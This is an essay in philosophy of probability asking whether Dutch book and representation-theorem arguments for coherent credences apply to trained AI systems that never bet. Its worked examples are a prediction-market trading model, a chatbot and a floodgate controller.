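# Whether coherence arguments constrain the credences of trained AI policies that are never tested by betting

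## Credences, trained policies and three ways of never betting

Coherence arguments combine theorems about degrees of belief with some philosophical claims. Most of the theorems prove that anyone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability is open to something bad, such as a guaranteed loss of money. The best-known versions are about bets, and philosophers and economists devised them with people in mind. Writers on artificial intelligence have since used the same theorems to argue that capable AI systems will have probabilistic beliefs. Most AI systems are never offered bets, though. A chess program picks moves, a language model continues a text, and a dam controller opens and closes gates. Whether the theorems apply to such systems depends a good deal on what one counts as their beliefs.

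### The probability axioms

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, usually a number from 0 to 1. The textbook chapter *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief* motivates the idea with a physicist who believes both that nuclear fusion is a viable energy source and that her brakes work. She stakes her life on the brakes every day but would never stake it on fusion. Credences can represent this difference, which is lost if we say only that she believes both propositions.

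The probability axioms, which Andrey Kolmogorov published in 1933, are short when there are only finitely many outcomes. List the outcomes so that exactly one of them will happen, and let an event be any set of outcomes. Then:

- every event gets a number of at least 0;
- the event that contains all the outcomes gets 1;
- if events A and B have no outcome in common, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

Suppose a forecaster has credence 0.5 that the sea outside a dam will stay low tonight, 0.4 that it will be raised and 0.1 that there will be a storm surge. The probability axioms then require her credence in "raised or surge" to be 0.5. If she sets it at 0.6 and keeps the others the same, her credences are incoherent, because no probability distribution could produce all four numbers. Coherent credences can still be inaccurate. A forecaster who gives 0.9 to a surge on a calm night, and 0.1 to everything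 else combined, is coherent. Calibration is a separate virtue. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, the things she rates at 80% happen 80% of the time.

### What training rewards

A policy is the learned rule that maps what a system observes, including any instruction, to what it does. Large language models are usually trained in two stages. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes the first, in which the network takes in a sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A loss function measures how far those probabilities are from a distribution that gives probability 1 to the token that actually came next, and an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to reduce this loss. The second stage is reinforcement learning. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training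 of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that samples responses to a prompt, gives each a numerical reward, and adjusts the parameters to make high-reward responses more likely, typically with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model.

Both stages of training grade the network's outputs. The standard reward for training reasoning models is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that a lucky guess then earns as much as a confident correct answer, and an admission of ignorance earns as little as a mistake. A model with a one in ten chance of being right gains 0.1 on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace models' confident falsehoods to this incentive, which they find in the usual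 tests as well as in training. Two networks with identical outputs would earn identical rewards whatever credences lay behind those outputs, if any did. Next-token training scores the probabilities a network assigns to tokens, and Damani and colleagues' own method adds a reward for accurate confidence stated as a number in the text, but these probabilities and numbers are also outputs.

### Four meanings of "the model's credence"

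When a researcher reports that a model is 80% confident of something, the figure may be an output probability, a stated probability, an as-if credence or a reading of an internal state.

An output probability is the probability that the network's final layer assigns to its next token or action. For example, one can ask a model whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club* and read off the probability of "Yes". Keeling and Street object that output probabilities attach to tokens, whereas credences attach to propositions. "Sure" and "absolutely" also affirm the proposition, so one might add their probabilities to that of "Yes", then discard irrelevant tokens such as "triangle" and rescale. But it is unclear how to count "probably" and "unsure", and rewording the question can change the result.

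The final layer makes the probabilities of all next tokens sum to 1 by construction, so the network's next-token probabilities are always coherent for any single prompt, but not necessarily across prompts. The network computes the probabilities of "Yes" to "Will the home side win?", "Will it draw?" and "Will it win or draw?" in separate runs, and nothing in the final layer makes the first two add up to the third.

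A stated probability is a number the system gives when someone asks how likely something is. Verbal hedges such as "almost certain" express confidence less precisely. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) measures hedges and stated percentages separately, alongside token probabilities and the frequency of each answer over repeated samples. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares the hypothesis that a stated number is only a readout of token probabilities with the hypothesis that it reflects a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. If the readout hypothesis were right, the distinction between stated and output probabilities would matter much less.

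An as-if credence is one that an observer assigns to a system because it would explain the system's choices, whether or not anything inside the system encodes it. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) let five small Qwen2.5 models answer or pass, with 1 point for a right answer, minus 2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. If p is the probability of being right, answering has an expected score of p − 2(1 − p), or 3p − 2, which is positive only when p exceeds 2/3. A model that passes therefore acts as if its credence were no higher than 2/3. Under a different prompt, the same models reported confidence of 90 or more out of 100 in 13,121 of 15,000 responses, and they passed on 26.8% of those. Every as-if credence depends on an assumption about the system's goals. Here the assumption is that the models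 were trying to maximize their score, but models this small may simply have ignored the scoring.

An internal state is a pattern of activation inside the network that may carry information about how likely something is. Researchers look for one with a probe, a simple classifier that takes only the activations as input and is trained to predict, for example, whether an answer is correct. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but does not by itself show that the network has a credence. Keeling and Street note that activations could predict truth even if they encoded something more like a desire, as long as the desire happened to correlate with truth. Herrmann and Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four criteria that an internal representation must meet to count usefully as a belief, and allows that language models may have no representations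 that meet them.

Philosophers disagreed about what credences are long before language models existed. In Keeling and Street's terms, mentalists hold that credences are real psychological states that help to cause behaviour, while behaviourists treat them as constructs derived from choices. Philosophers also disagree about whether a credence is an explicit judgement. Elliott (2024), in *The Measurement of Subjective Probability*, takes credences to be implicit attitudes, which can operate without the believer being aware of them. On that view, a stated number is at best evidence of a credence.

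An experiment in Kumaran's (2026) *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* shows how much the four can differ. Models answered a question and, in a separate step, rated their confidence. Later they saw their answer again and either committed to it, in which case it would go to a fictitious user, or abstained. Kumaran measured how well each signal sorted right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In four models that answered without step-by-step reasoning, output probabilities scored between 0.62 and 0.80, and confidence ratings only between 0.51 and 0.68. Across 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and rating format, the ratings scored on average 0.16 higher at predicting whether the model would later commit than at predicting correctness. Output probabilities showed no reliable gap. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe on the activations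 just after the answer scored about 0.94 at predicting the later decision and about 0.66 at predicting correctness.

A decision to commit or abstain shows only whether an as-if credence is above or below some threshold. But signals that rank the same answers differently cannot all measure the same number. It is less settled which signal best tracks the truth. Among models that reasoned before answering, the ratings were better than output probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones in four of seven comparisons.

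### Three ways of never betting

Bets are used to measure credences. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares credence with mass. A lump of iron has no numbers inside it, so we measure its mass by seeing what it does on a balance. The classical test for credences uses a ticket that pays £1 if it rains and nothing otherwise. If £0.70 is the most someone would pay for the ticket, her credence in rain is 0.7. The book later rejects this as a definition of credence, but the Dutch book argument depends on some link between credences and betting prices, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* makes explicit. There are three different ways in which a system can go untested by bets.

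A trained policy may have betting dispositions that nobody elicits. Suppose a firm trains a model to trade on prediction markets and then uses it only to summarise the news. There are still facts about which bets the model would take at which prices, and they go unrecorded only because nobody offers it a bet.

A policy may also answer betting questions even though training never shaped those answers. This is roughly the position of an ordinary chatbot, which will give a price to anyone who types in a wager. Its training text teaches it what people tend to write about odds, but no reward ever depended on whether its own prices were good. Reinforcement learning acts directly only on what a model produces. When Clay and colleagues rewarded models solely for producing one exact film quotation, a model that already did so about 3.5% of the time learned the behavior, but a smaller one that started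 at about 0.5% never did.

Training can still change a model's answers to questions it wasn't trained on, because the same parameters produce all its answers. Damani and colleagues trained a model on correctness alone, without asking it to state its confidence. On question sets outside that training, the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy averaged 0.46, compared with 0.40 for the original model. So the chatbot's prices are real behaviour, and they may change as a side effect of training for something else.

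A system may also have no way to take a bet. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Gate Control*, Kristjansen, Larsen and colleagues (2026) trained controllers in simulation for Ringkøbing Fjord on the Danish west coast, where human operators currently work the 14 gates between the fjord and the North Sea. The fjord's water level has to stay within a 25-centimetre band, the gates have to be shut when the levels of the fjord and the sea differ by more than a metre, and fish and boats need to get through. Reinforcement learning produces a decision tree that maps each state of the system to an action. The simulator uses the weather forecast, but the tree never receives it as an input. Every six hours, when an updated forecast arrives, the method learns a new tree.

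A simpler case is the controller of a single floodgate, which reads the water level on each side every ten minutes and opens or closes the gate. Nobody can offer it a bet on a storm surge, because it has no input for the offer and no output that would count as accepting. The question of what it would pay for the bet therefore has no answer unless someone rebuilds it into a different system.

Such a controller has no stated probabilities or output probabilities, because the tree returns only an action. (A neural network might put probabilities on "open" and "close", but those would be chances of acting, not estimates about the sea.) An engineer can still assign it as-if credences. Suppose that closing the gate does 1 unit of harm, in wear and stranded fish, and that leaving it open does 10 units if a surge comes and none if it does not. Closing does less expected harm when the probability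 of a surge is above 0.1, so an engineer who sees the gate close can assign the controller a credence of at least 0.1. If she had put the harm from a surge at 5 units, the same action would have given her a minimum of 0.2. The controller also has credences in the internal-state sense, but only barely, because the Danish method picks actions by their estimated long-run reward, which mixes how likely a bad outcome is with how bad it would be.

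### Must, ought, and can anyone describe it so?

The claim that AI systems will have coherent credences can answer several questions. One is whether incoherence is impossible, or at least would hurt a system's performance, given how the system came about or how well it performs. This is a question of fact, and a single well-trained, successful, incoherent system would refute the strongest answer, that incoherence is impossible.

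Whether credences ought to be coherent depends on the standard used to judge them. *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief* separates practical rationality, which concerns how an attitude bears on action, from theoretical rationality, which judges an attitude as a representation of the world. The two can conflict, as in Pascal's Wager, where believing in God might benefit the believer greatly and still be a mistake on the evidence. An argument from lost money bears most directly on the practical standard. It is unclear whether any "ought" applies to the floodgate controller itself rather than to the engineers who built it.

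The weakest question is whether an observer can describe the system as having coherent credences, which requires only one probability distribution that fits. If a gate closes once, its closing fits every distribution that makes a surge likely enough. If a chatbot assigns 0.7 to both an event and its not happening, no distribution yields both numbers, though one might still fit the chatbot's choices. A successful description does not show that the system had to fit one, or that it would have been at fault if it had not.

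The arguments differ mainly in where they start. Dutch book arguments start from a set of bets, each fair by the agent's own credences, that together lose it money whatever happens. Representation theorems start from choices. Savage, for example, proved that preferences meeting certain axioms match those of an expected-utility maximiser with a single probability function. Cox's theorem derives the rules of probability from conditions on any numerical scale of plausibility, without using bets or choices. Accuracy arguments use scoring rules, which penalise a forecast according to what then happens. They show that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set scores better in every possible case. Closely related arguments compare whole policies in the same way. Arguments from task performance start from a policy's regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible performance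 on the same tasks, and infer what the policy must encode.

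## Dutch book theorems and bets that are never offered

Suppose someone's fair price is 0.4 for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains tomorrow, and 0.5 for a ticket that pays 1 if it doesn't. At a fair price she is equally willing to buy or sell, so a bettor can buy both tickets from her for 0.9. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the bettor collects 1 and she loses 0.1 whether or not it rains. If her prices had been 0.6 and 0.5, the bettor would have sold her both tickets for 1.1 and paid out 1.

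Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician, proved in 1937 that a Dutch book can be made against people with incoherent prices and against nobody else. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, states the theorem for any finite list of events: no Dutch book exists against a set of prices if and only if some probability distribution yields all of them.

The forecaster at the dam shows why incoherent prices allow a Dutch book. She had credence 0.4 in a raised sea, 0.1 in a storm surge and 0.6 in "raised or surge". If those are her prices, a bettor can sell her a ticket on "raised or surge" for 0.6 and buy the two separate tickets from her for a total of 0.5. The payouts cancel whatever the sea does, so she loses 0.1.

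The converse is that coherent prices never allow a Dutch book. If a single probability distribution yields all her prices, every ticket traded at those prices has an expected gain of zero under that distribution. Any finite collection of tickets then also has an expected gain of zero, so it can't lose money in every possible case. Kemeny and Lehman independently published proofs of the converse in 1955. Without it, the Dutch book argument would give no reason to be coherent, since coherent people might also be exposed to sure losses. Alan Hájek makes a comparison in a survey also called *Dutch Book Arguments*. People who break any given rule will eventually die, but that is no reason to follow the rule, because people who follow it will die too.

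### Measuring incoherence by arbitrage profit

The size of the best Dutch book measures how far a set of prices is from coherence. A bettor chooses a stake b for each event, positive to buy tickets and negative to sell them. If the agent's price for an event is p, the bettor makes b(1 − p) when the event happens and −bp when it doesn't. The arbitrage profit is the largest total the bettor can guarantee whatever the outcome, provided that the absolute values of the stakes add up to no more than 1. Since the profit in each outcome is a linear function of the stakes, finding the best stakes is a linear program, an optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.

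In the rain example, the bettor does best by buying half a ticket of each kind. This costs 0.45 and returns 0.5, for an arbitrage profit of 0.05. In the dam example, the three-ticket book guarantees 0.1 on total stakes of 3, or about 0.033 per unit. But the forecaster also had credence 0.5 in a low sea, so the bettor does better by selling her only two tickets, "low" for 0.5 and "raised or surge" for 0.6. One of these must pay 1, so the book guarantees 0.1 on total stakes of 2, or 0.05 per unit.

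In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) prove that the arbitrage profit equals the largest gap between the stated numbers and the nearest coherent ones. Suppose the stated numbers are 0.4 for rain and 0.5 for no rain. Coherent prices for the two add up to 1, so the numbers have to rise by a total of 0.1. Splitting the rise equally gives 0.45 and 0.55, so the largest gap is 0.05.

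Let d be the largest gap between the agent's prices and the nearest coherent prices. At the coherent prices, the bettor's expected profit is zero. Switching to the agent's actual prices raises it by at most d per unit staked, and a guaranteed profit can't be higher than an expected one, so the bettor can guarantee at most d per unit staked. The rest of the proof uses the minimax theorem, a result about two-player games, to show that the bettor can always guarantee d.

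Andrews and Sarkar use this measure to score language models' forecasts of stock returns, though nobody placed any bets. They point out that it describes a model's responses, which may not match any beliefs. It also depends on which events one asks about, and adding events can never lower it. A forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% gets a perfect score of zero.

A guaranteed loss of 0.05 and a distance of 0.05 from coherence are the same mathematical fact, and the distance exists whether or not anyone trades. The equality does not explain why anyone should care about the distance.

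### From the theorem to an argument about credences

To conclude that credences ought to be coherent, the classical argument adds five assumptions:

- credences fix betting prices, so that someone with credence 0.4 in rain will buy or sell the ticket at 0.4;
- bets can be combined, so that someone who accepts each of several bets will accept them all together;
- money matters linearly, each extra pound being worth as much as the last;
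- every bet is eventually settled;
- someone offers the bets.

The first assumption suits the model that a firm trained to trade on prediction markets and now uses to summarise the news. Training rewarded it for good prices, so its credences, if it has any, are probably related to the prices it would accept. But the most profitable price does not always match the trader's credences. Brian Skyrms observes in *Coherence* (1987) that a bookmaker who knows his customers may do best to post odds far from his real degrees of belief, and sometimes even incoherent odds.

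The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who has to post a price on a claim. She knows the claim is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, but not which. Any price strictly between 0 and 1 exposes her to a logically guaranteed loss, while a price of 0 or 1 might be right. Her evidence may still support a credence of 0.5. Similarly, training a model on trading profit could make it post coherent prices without making any credences behind them coherent.

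The chatbot's prices may be even less related to any credences it has, because training never rewarded those prices. The floodgate controller has no prices.

### When the offer changes the belief

Even where credences normally guide bets, offering a bet can change the credence it was meant to measure. Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014), in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, distinguish two ways this happens. The bet may affect the event, as when someone who is confident of falling asleep tonight may lie awake if she has money on it. Or the offer may be evidence about the event, as when the person proposing the bet seems to know more than the person being offered it.

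On one account, a bet on A is acceptable if its price is no higher than the agent's credence that A would be true if she made the bet, given that she has the opportunity to make it. This credence equals her plain credence in A only when the bet would not influence A and the opportunity to bet is not evidence about A. Frank Ramsey, whose 1926 essay "Truth and Probability" introduced the Dutch book argument, already saw the difficulty. He compared it to measuring an electric field by introducing a charge, which disturbs the field.

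One could defend betting as a measure of credence by comparing it to a thermometer, which is still useful even though it fails outside a certain range. Rabinowicz and Eriksson reply that there is no range of propositions for which betting is reliable, because the offer of a bet could in principle be evidence about anything.

For trained policies the problem is hard to avoid, because a wager typed into a chatbot's prompt is itself a new input. The price the chatbot gives is conditional on that wager and need not match anything the network would have relied on without it. Much smaller changes to the prompt can also matter. Andrews and Sarkar found that a note saying the user's phone battery was at 70% made one model's forecasts less coherent. The trading model faces the evidential version of the problem, since a willing seller in a market often knows more than the buyer. The floodgate controller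 avoids interference only because nobody can offer it a bet.

### Combining, valuing and settling the bets

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone with $4 who needs $2 for the bus might accept either of two $2 bets but not both, because losing both would mean walking home. The example counts against assuming either that bets can be combined or that every dollar has the same value. Skyrms answers by stating the payoffs in utility, a scale of value, and adding up the utilities instead of the goods. He compares the critics' examples to mixing a quart of water with a quart of alcohol, which yields less than two quarts, and this doesn't refute arithmetic. But the usual definition of utility relies on a representation theorem, which is also used to argue for coherent credences. Hájek points out that the Dutch book argument may then be redundant.

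A model rewarded in proportion to its trading profit may treat the value of money as linear more reliably than people do. A chatbot gains and loses nothing from the wagers that users type in. It also prices each one in a separate conversation, usually with no record of the others, so it never holds the combination of bets that would lose money. If a firm promised to honour every price its chatbot quoted, incoherent prices would cost the firm money and give it a reason to care about coherence. Andrews recommends testing a language model's coherence within one fixed role, such as weather forecaster, because it isn't clear that numbers given in different roles should agree.

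A Dutch book guarantees a profit only if its bets are sure to be settled. Suppose someone sells two tickets on a mathematical conjecture that may never be proved or refuted, one that pays 1 on proof for 0.4 and one that pays 1 on refutation for 0.5. A bettor who buys both for 0.9 might never collect anything, so there is no guaranteed profit. For reasons like this, Brian Weatherson argued in 2003 that the right logic for Dutch books is intuitionistic logic, in which "A or not A" is not a law. This hardly affects the trading model, because prediction markets list questions that someone can settle, but a chatbot will give odds on almost anything, including questions that no one will ever be able to answer. In the floodgate case, the question does get settled, since the surge either comes or doesn't, but no bet depends on the outcome.

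### The missing bettor and the mirror-image theorem

None of the three systems currently faces a bettor who wants to exploit it. Most people don't either, and those who do can refuse to bet. Hájek compares the mere possibility of a Dutch book to the possibility of a painful death in Venice, which you face only if you go there but which is hardly a reason to stay away.

Some agents do face a real bettor. An agent that has to post prices will lose money if those prices are incoherent and a competent opponent who wants to win money chooses which side of each bet to take. A model that quotes prices to anyone on an exchange is in roughly this position, but a model that summarises the news is not.

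*Understanding as No-Arbitrage (2026)* proposes adding the missing bettor during training, as an adversary that penalises a language model for probabilities open to arbitrage. Any resulting coherence in the model's stated probabilities would come from the penalty, since de Finetti's theorem guarantees only that the adversary would have something to penalise as long as the probabilities were incoherent.

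Hájek also noticed that reversing every bet in a Dutch book turns the agent's sure loss into a sure gain. The woman who prices rain at 0.4 and no rain at 0.5 could buy both tickets for 0.9 and collect 1 herself. This gives a second theorem, that anyone with incoherent prices can make a set of fair bets that is certain to win. Hájek calls the corresponding argument that people ought to be incoherent the "Czech Book" argument. If possible losses count against incoherence, it is hard to see why possible gains shouldn't count in its favour.

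His repair, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, is to assume that agents accept favourable bets as well as exactly fair ones. Someone with coherent credences of 0.4 in rain and 0.6 in no rain would then buy the first ticket for 0.3 and the second for 0.5, so she would pay 0.8 in total and collect 1 whether or not it rains. Both coherent and incoherent agents can therefore make sure gains, but only incoherent agents can suffer sure losses, because bets that each have an expected gain of at least zero under the same probability distribution can't add up to a loss in every case.

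This restores the advantage of coherence for agents who bet, but the sure loss and the sure gain both remain hypothetical for a system that never bets.

### Ramsey's reply: ordinary action as betting

Ramsey would have denied that many systems never bet. In "Truth and Probability" he wrote that "all our lives we are in a sense betting". Someone who goes to the station is betting that a train will run, and if she doubted it enough she would stay at home. By the same reasoning, a floodgate controller that leaves its gate open is betting that there will be no surge.

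But a single bet of this kind is never a Dutch book, because neither choice is a sure loss. Closing the gate is better if a surge comes, and leaving it open is better if it doesn't.

Suppose the controller has a second gate on the same sea. A surge does 10 units of harm through each open gate, closing the first gate does 2, and closing the second does 1. If the controller closes only the first gate, the total harm is 12 with a surge and 2 without one. If it had closed only the second, the total would have been 11 or 1. The controller has therefore done one unit more harm than necessary whether or not there is a surge, even though no bettor was involved. No single credence fits both choices, because closing the first gate makes sense only if the probability of a surge is at least 0.2, and leaving the second open makes sense only if it is at most 0.1.

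So Ramsey's reply can apply to a system that has no way to take a bet, but only if the system faces several decisions about the same event, the harms add up, and the stakes happen to expose the disagreement. A hostile bettor would look for such stakes, whereas an engineer installing two gates has to accept whatever stakes the site has. If closing either gate did 1 unit of harm, one could not be sure in advance that the same controller would cause unnecessary harm.

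The reply works less well for a chatbot trained only on whether its answers are correct, because such a chatbot never gains by abstaining, whereas Ramsey's traveller can stay at home. For the chatbot, answering is a bet worth taking at any odds, so its answers show at most which answer it rates highest.

### Dutch books as a sign of inconsistency

Another reply drops the prediction that the agent will lose money. Ramsey wrote that the choices of someone with incoherent credences would depend on how her options were presented, which would be absurd, and only then mentioned that a cunning bettor could exploit her. Skyrms therefore treats the bettor as "a dramatic device" and the Dutch book as a symptom of the inconsistency. On this reading, the dam forecaster's mistake is to value the same thing at two prices. She would pay 0.6 for a ticket on "raised or surge" but only 0.5 in total for the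 two separate tickets, which together pay out in the same cases.

Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, calls this flaw "divided-mind inconsistency", which means giving the same thing two different evaluations at the same time, where the evaluations guide choice. He thinks the objection that there are no cunning bettors challenges only the story of an agent being exploited and doesn't address the flaw.

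The reading doesn't fit every violation of the axioms. If the axioms require certainty about all necessary truths, someone who hasn't heard that Fermat's Last Theorem has been proved and gives it a credence of 0.9 is incoherent, even though she may have evaluated only one proposition, once. Anyone who denies that bets can always be combined will also deny that the forecaster's two separate tickets are equivalent to the single one.

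The trading model is open to the charge even while it summarises the news, because the same fixed parameters contain all its betting dispositions. The chatbot's parameters are fixed too, so a change of mind can't excuse two different prices in two conversations. But it is doubtful that those prices guide any of its choices. Armendt says that the Dutch book argument presupposes beliefs that guide action and can't prove that anyone has them.

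The single-gate controller has no prices to compare. It may store estimates of the long-run reward of opening and closing the gate, which are evaluations of a sort. But it receives each situation in only one form, as a pair of water levels, so it cannot value the same option differently under two descriptions.

Mahtani (2015), in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, offers a narrower test of which sure losses reveal inconsistency. On her account, an agent is incoherent only if some set of bets he regards as fair loses money under every reinterpretation of the non-logical words. Her example is Alan, who has credence 0.6 that all whales are mammals and 0.5 that not all are. The bets he regards as fair lose him £0.10 even if "whales" means fish and "mammals" means pencils.

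Charlotte, by contrast, has credence 0.75 that London is a capital city, but she is only 80% sure that this is her credence. She will sell for £0.80 a ticket that pays £1 if her credence is 0.75, and a bettor who knows her credences can be certain that she will lose £0.20. Mahtani classes her as coherent, because the loss disappears if the word "credence" means something else. This is helpful for language models, which often report their own confidence badly, because the broader test would class a model as incoherent merely for being unsure of its own credences. But Mahtani's test still starts from bets that the agent would regard as fair, so it too does not cover the floodgate controller.

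### Can credences be defective without any valuations?

Of these replies, only the one in Christensen's (2001) *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism* is designed to apply to agents that value nothing. He denies that credences are just dispositions to choose. Low confidence can spoil an athlete's performance, and a patient's confidence that she is taking an effective drug can improve her health, without either of them choosing between options. He also finds it perfectly conceivable that a being with no preferences could use evidence to represent the world in degrees.

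On Christensen's view, credences are linked to bets because they justify regarding certain bets as fair. He considers a "simple agent", who values only money and values it linearly. If she has credence 2/3 in a proposition, she is justified in regarding as fair a bet that wins her $1 if it is true and costs her $2 if it is false. If her credences justify regarding each of several bets as fair, and those bets together guarantee a loss, then her credences are defective. Christensen sees no reason to attribute the defect to her unusual values, so he concludes that the same credences would be defective in anyone. He also suggests that the defect may occur even in agents who make no evaluations.

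The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to the last step. Credences justify a bet only in combination with preferences, so the sure loss shows that the combination is defective, but not necessarily that the credences are. A simple agent would benefit from being incoherent if the people around it always ran the book in reverse. Christensen supports the argument partly with an intuition that beliefs should fit together. He expects people to share this intuition even if they have never thought about whether probabilities add up.

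That intuition is reasonable about a person's opinions, since they are all opinions about one world. Whether it applies to a neural network depends on the network's internal states. If a language model has states that represent how likely things are, Christensen's argument implies that they are defective whenever they are incoherent, even if nobody ever offers the model a bet. But the argument gives no reason to expect that training has removed the defect. The floodgate controller probably has no such states and has only as-if credences, so any requirement that these be coherent would have to come from its choices.

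## Representation theorems: from choices to probabilities

Representation theorems derive an agent's probabilities and utilities from her preferences, so nobody has to quote a price. They therefore look better suited than the Dutch book to a floodgate controller, which makes choices but quotes no prices. Leonard Savage, an American statistician, proved the best-known theorem of this kind in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954).

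### States, outcomes and acts

In Savage's framework, a state is one way the world might be, in every respect that matters to the decision. An outcome is what the agent ends up with, and an act assigns an outcome to every state. Someone deciding whether to close a floodgate tonight might consider two states, a surge and no surge, and three outcomes: no harm, a flood, and the wear and stranded fish that come with a closed gate. The act of leaving the gate open leads to a flood if there is a surge and to no harm otherwise. Closing it leads to wear and stranded fish in both states.

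The axioms restrict the agent's preferences between acts. The main ones require that:

- she can rank all acts, with ties allowed but no cycles;
- where two acts lead to the same outcome in some states, that shared outcome makes no difference to which act she prefers (the "sure-thing principle");
- she ranks outcomes the same way in every state;
- if she would rather stake a prize on one event than on another, she would do so whatever the prize;
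- she is not indifferent between all outcomes;
- given any strict preference between two acts, she can divide the states so finely that changing what happens in any one piece would not reverse it.

A further axiom covers acts with infinitely many outcomes. If her preferences satisfy all the axioms, there is exactly one probability function P and one utility function u (apart from the choice of zero and unit) such that she always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. An act's expected utility is the sum, over its possible outcomes x, of P(the act leads to x) × u(x).

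The probabilities come from her choices about which event a prize should depend on. Suppose she would rather win £100 if there is a surge than if four coin tosses all land heads, but would rather win it if three tosses all land heads than if there is a surge. If she regards all sequences of tosses as equally likely, her probability for a surge is between 1/16 and 1/8. Ten tosses have 1,024 possible sequences, and comparing the surge with larger and larger sets of them narrows her probability to a range 1/1,024 wide. The last axiom guarantees that she can keep narrowing the range in this way, so that only one number fits all her choices.

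Given the probabilities, we can work out her utilities from her preferences. If she is indifferent between closing the gate and a gamble with a 0.1 chance of a flood and a 0.9 chance of no harm, then closing the gate is a tenth as bad for her as a flood.

### Acts that no gate can perform

Two states and three outcomes give nine possible acts and 36 pairs of acts to compare. The floodgate controller chooses between only two of the nine. No gate could perform most of the others, such as the act that causes a flood if there is no surge and no harm if there is one.

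Savage needs these strange acts. A flood normally comes only with a surge, so a reluctance to risk a flood could reflect either a high probability of a surge or a great dislike of floods. The theorem separates the two by comparing the same outcome across different states. The last axiom also requires infinitely many states, and therefore infinitely many acts. Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, notes that theorists regard the conditions needed for a unique probability function as the least plausible in any representation theorem, and quotes James Joyce's verdict that the uniqueness is "mostly smoke and mirrors".

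One can ask a person or a chatbot whether they would prefer a flood on a calm night to a closed gate on a stormy one. A chatbot will answer, though its training never rewarded the answer. The controller has no input for the question. It is more accurate to say that the controller lacks most of the preferences Savage's axioms are about than to say that it violates the axioms.

### Testing a finite set of choices

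Economists have developed tests that need only the choices an agent has actually made. Andrews recommends testing language models with one that Federico Echenique and Kota Saito published in 2015. The agent gets a budget and a list of tickets, each paying £1 in one state and nothing in the others, and decides how many of each to buy. The prices and the budget change from round to round.

Suppose the model trained to trade on prediction markets has £10, and tickets on a surge and on calm (no surge) cost £0.50 each. It buys 12 surge tickets and 8 calm ones. The test assumes that an extra pound never becomes more valuable as the buyer gets richer, so buying more surge tickets at equal prices makes sense only if a surge is at least as likely as not. In the next round, the model has £20, surge tickets cost £0.40 and calm ones £0.60, and it buys 14 surge tickets and 24 calm ones. Buying more of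 the tickets that cost one and a half times as much makes sense only if calm is at least one and a half times as likely as a surge. The probability of a surge would then be at most 0.4, so no single probability fits both purchases.

Echenique and Saito's condition generalises this reasoning. It covers every list of pairs of payoffs, the first larger than the second, in which each state and each round appears as often among the larger payoffs as among the smaller ones. Each pair gives a ratio, which is the price of the ticket behind the larger payoff divided by the price of the ticket behind the smaller. The condition is that the product of a list's ratios never exceeds 1. In the example, 12 exceeds 8 in the first round and 24 exceeds 14 in the second, so the product is (0.50/0.50) × (0.60/0.40) = 1.5, which violates the condition. The balancing makes the unknown probabilities cancel out,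 along with the unknown value of an extra pound in each round's budget. Some probabilities and utilities of the assumed kind fit the choices if and only if the condition holds.

A linear program can check every list at once, and no further test of the same choices could reject a model that passes. Andrews wrote in August 2026 that nobody appeared to have run such a test on a language model. The test would suit the trading model, and a chatbot could take it as a series of made-up shopping problems, but the controller never faces a menu with prices.

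The result also depends on assuming that money is worth the same in every state. Suppose that a surge would leave the trading firm with £13 of repairs to pay for. After a surge, the first £13 would then be very valuable and any further money much less useful. Buying 12 surge tickets in the first round and only 14 in the second, with twice the budget, is then reasonable, and the two purchases fit any probability of a surge strictly between 0 and 1. Echenique and Saito have a version of the test that allows for this, but passing it may reveal very little about a model's credences.

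### One choice, many probabilities

The floodgate shows the same problem in its simplest form. Suppose closing the gate gains 40 units if a surge comes, by preventing damage, and loses 5 if none does. With probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, the weighted gain is 8 and the weighted loss is 4, so the gate should close. But a probability of 0.5 for each state, with a gain of 16 and a loss of 8, gives the same weighted gain and loss. An engineer who sees only the gate's behaviour can't tell these descriptions apart.

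Infinitely many other pairs of probability and utility functions represent the same preferences. If we halve the probability of a state relative to the rest and double the utility of every outcome in it, the ranking of acts stays the same. This is true even for an agent with preferences over all of Savage's acts. His third axiom requires her to rank outcomes the same way in every state, and doubling all the utilities in one state doesn't change that ranking. Savage's probability function is unique only among representations in which each outcome has the same utility in every state.

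Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane made this point about state-dependent utility in 1990. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, draw on their work and add that the standard theorems cannot correctly represent an agent whose utilities vary with the state. If the theorems were used as an argument about how people ought to be, they would also imply that nobody ought to have such utilities. That is implausible, since an extra pump is worth more in a flood.

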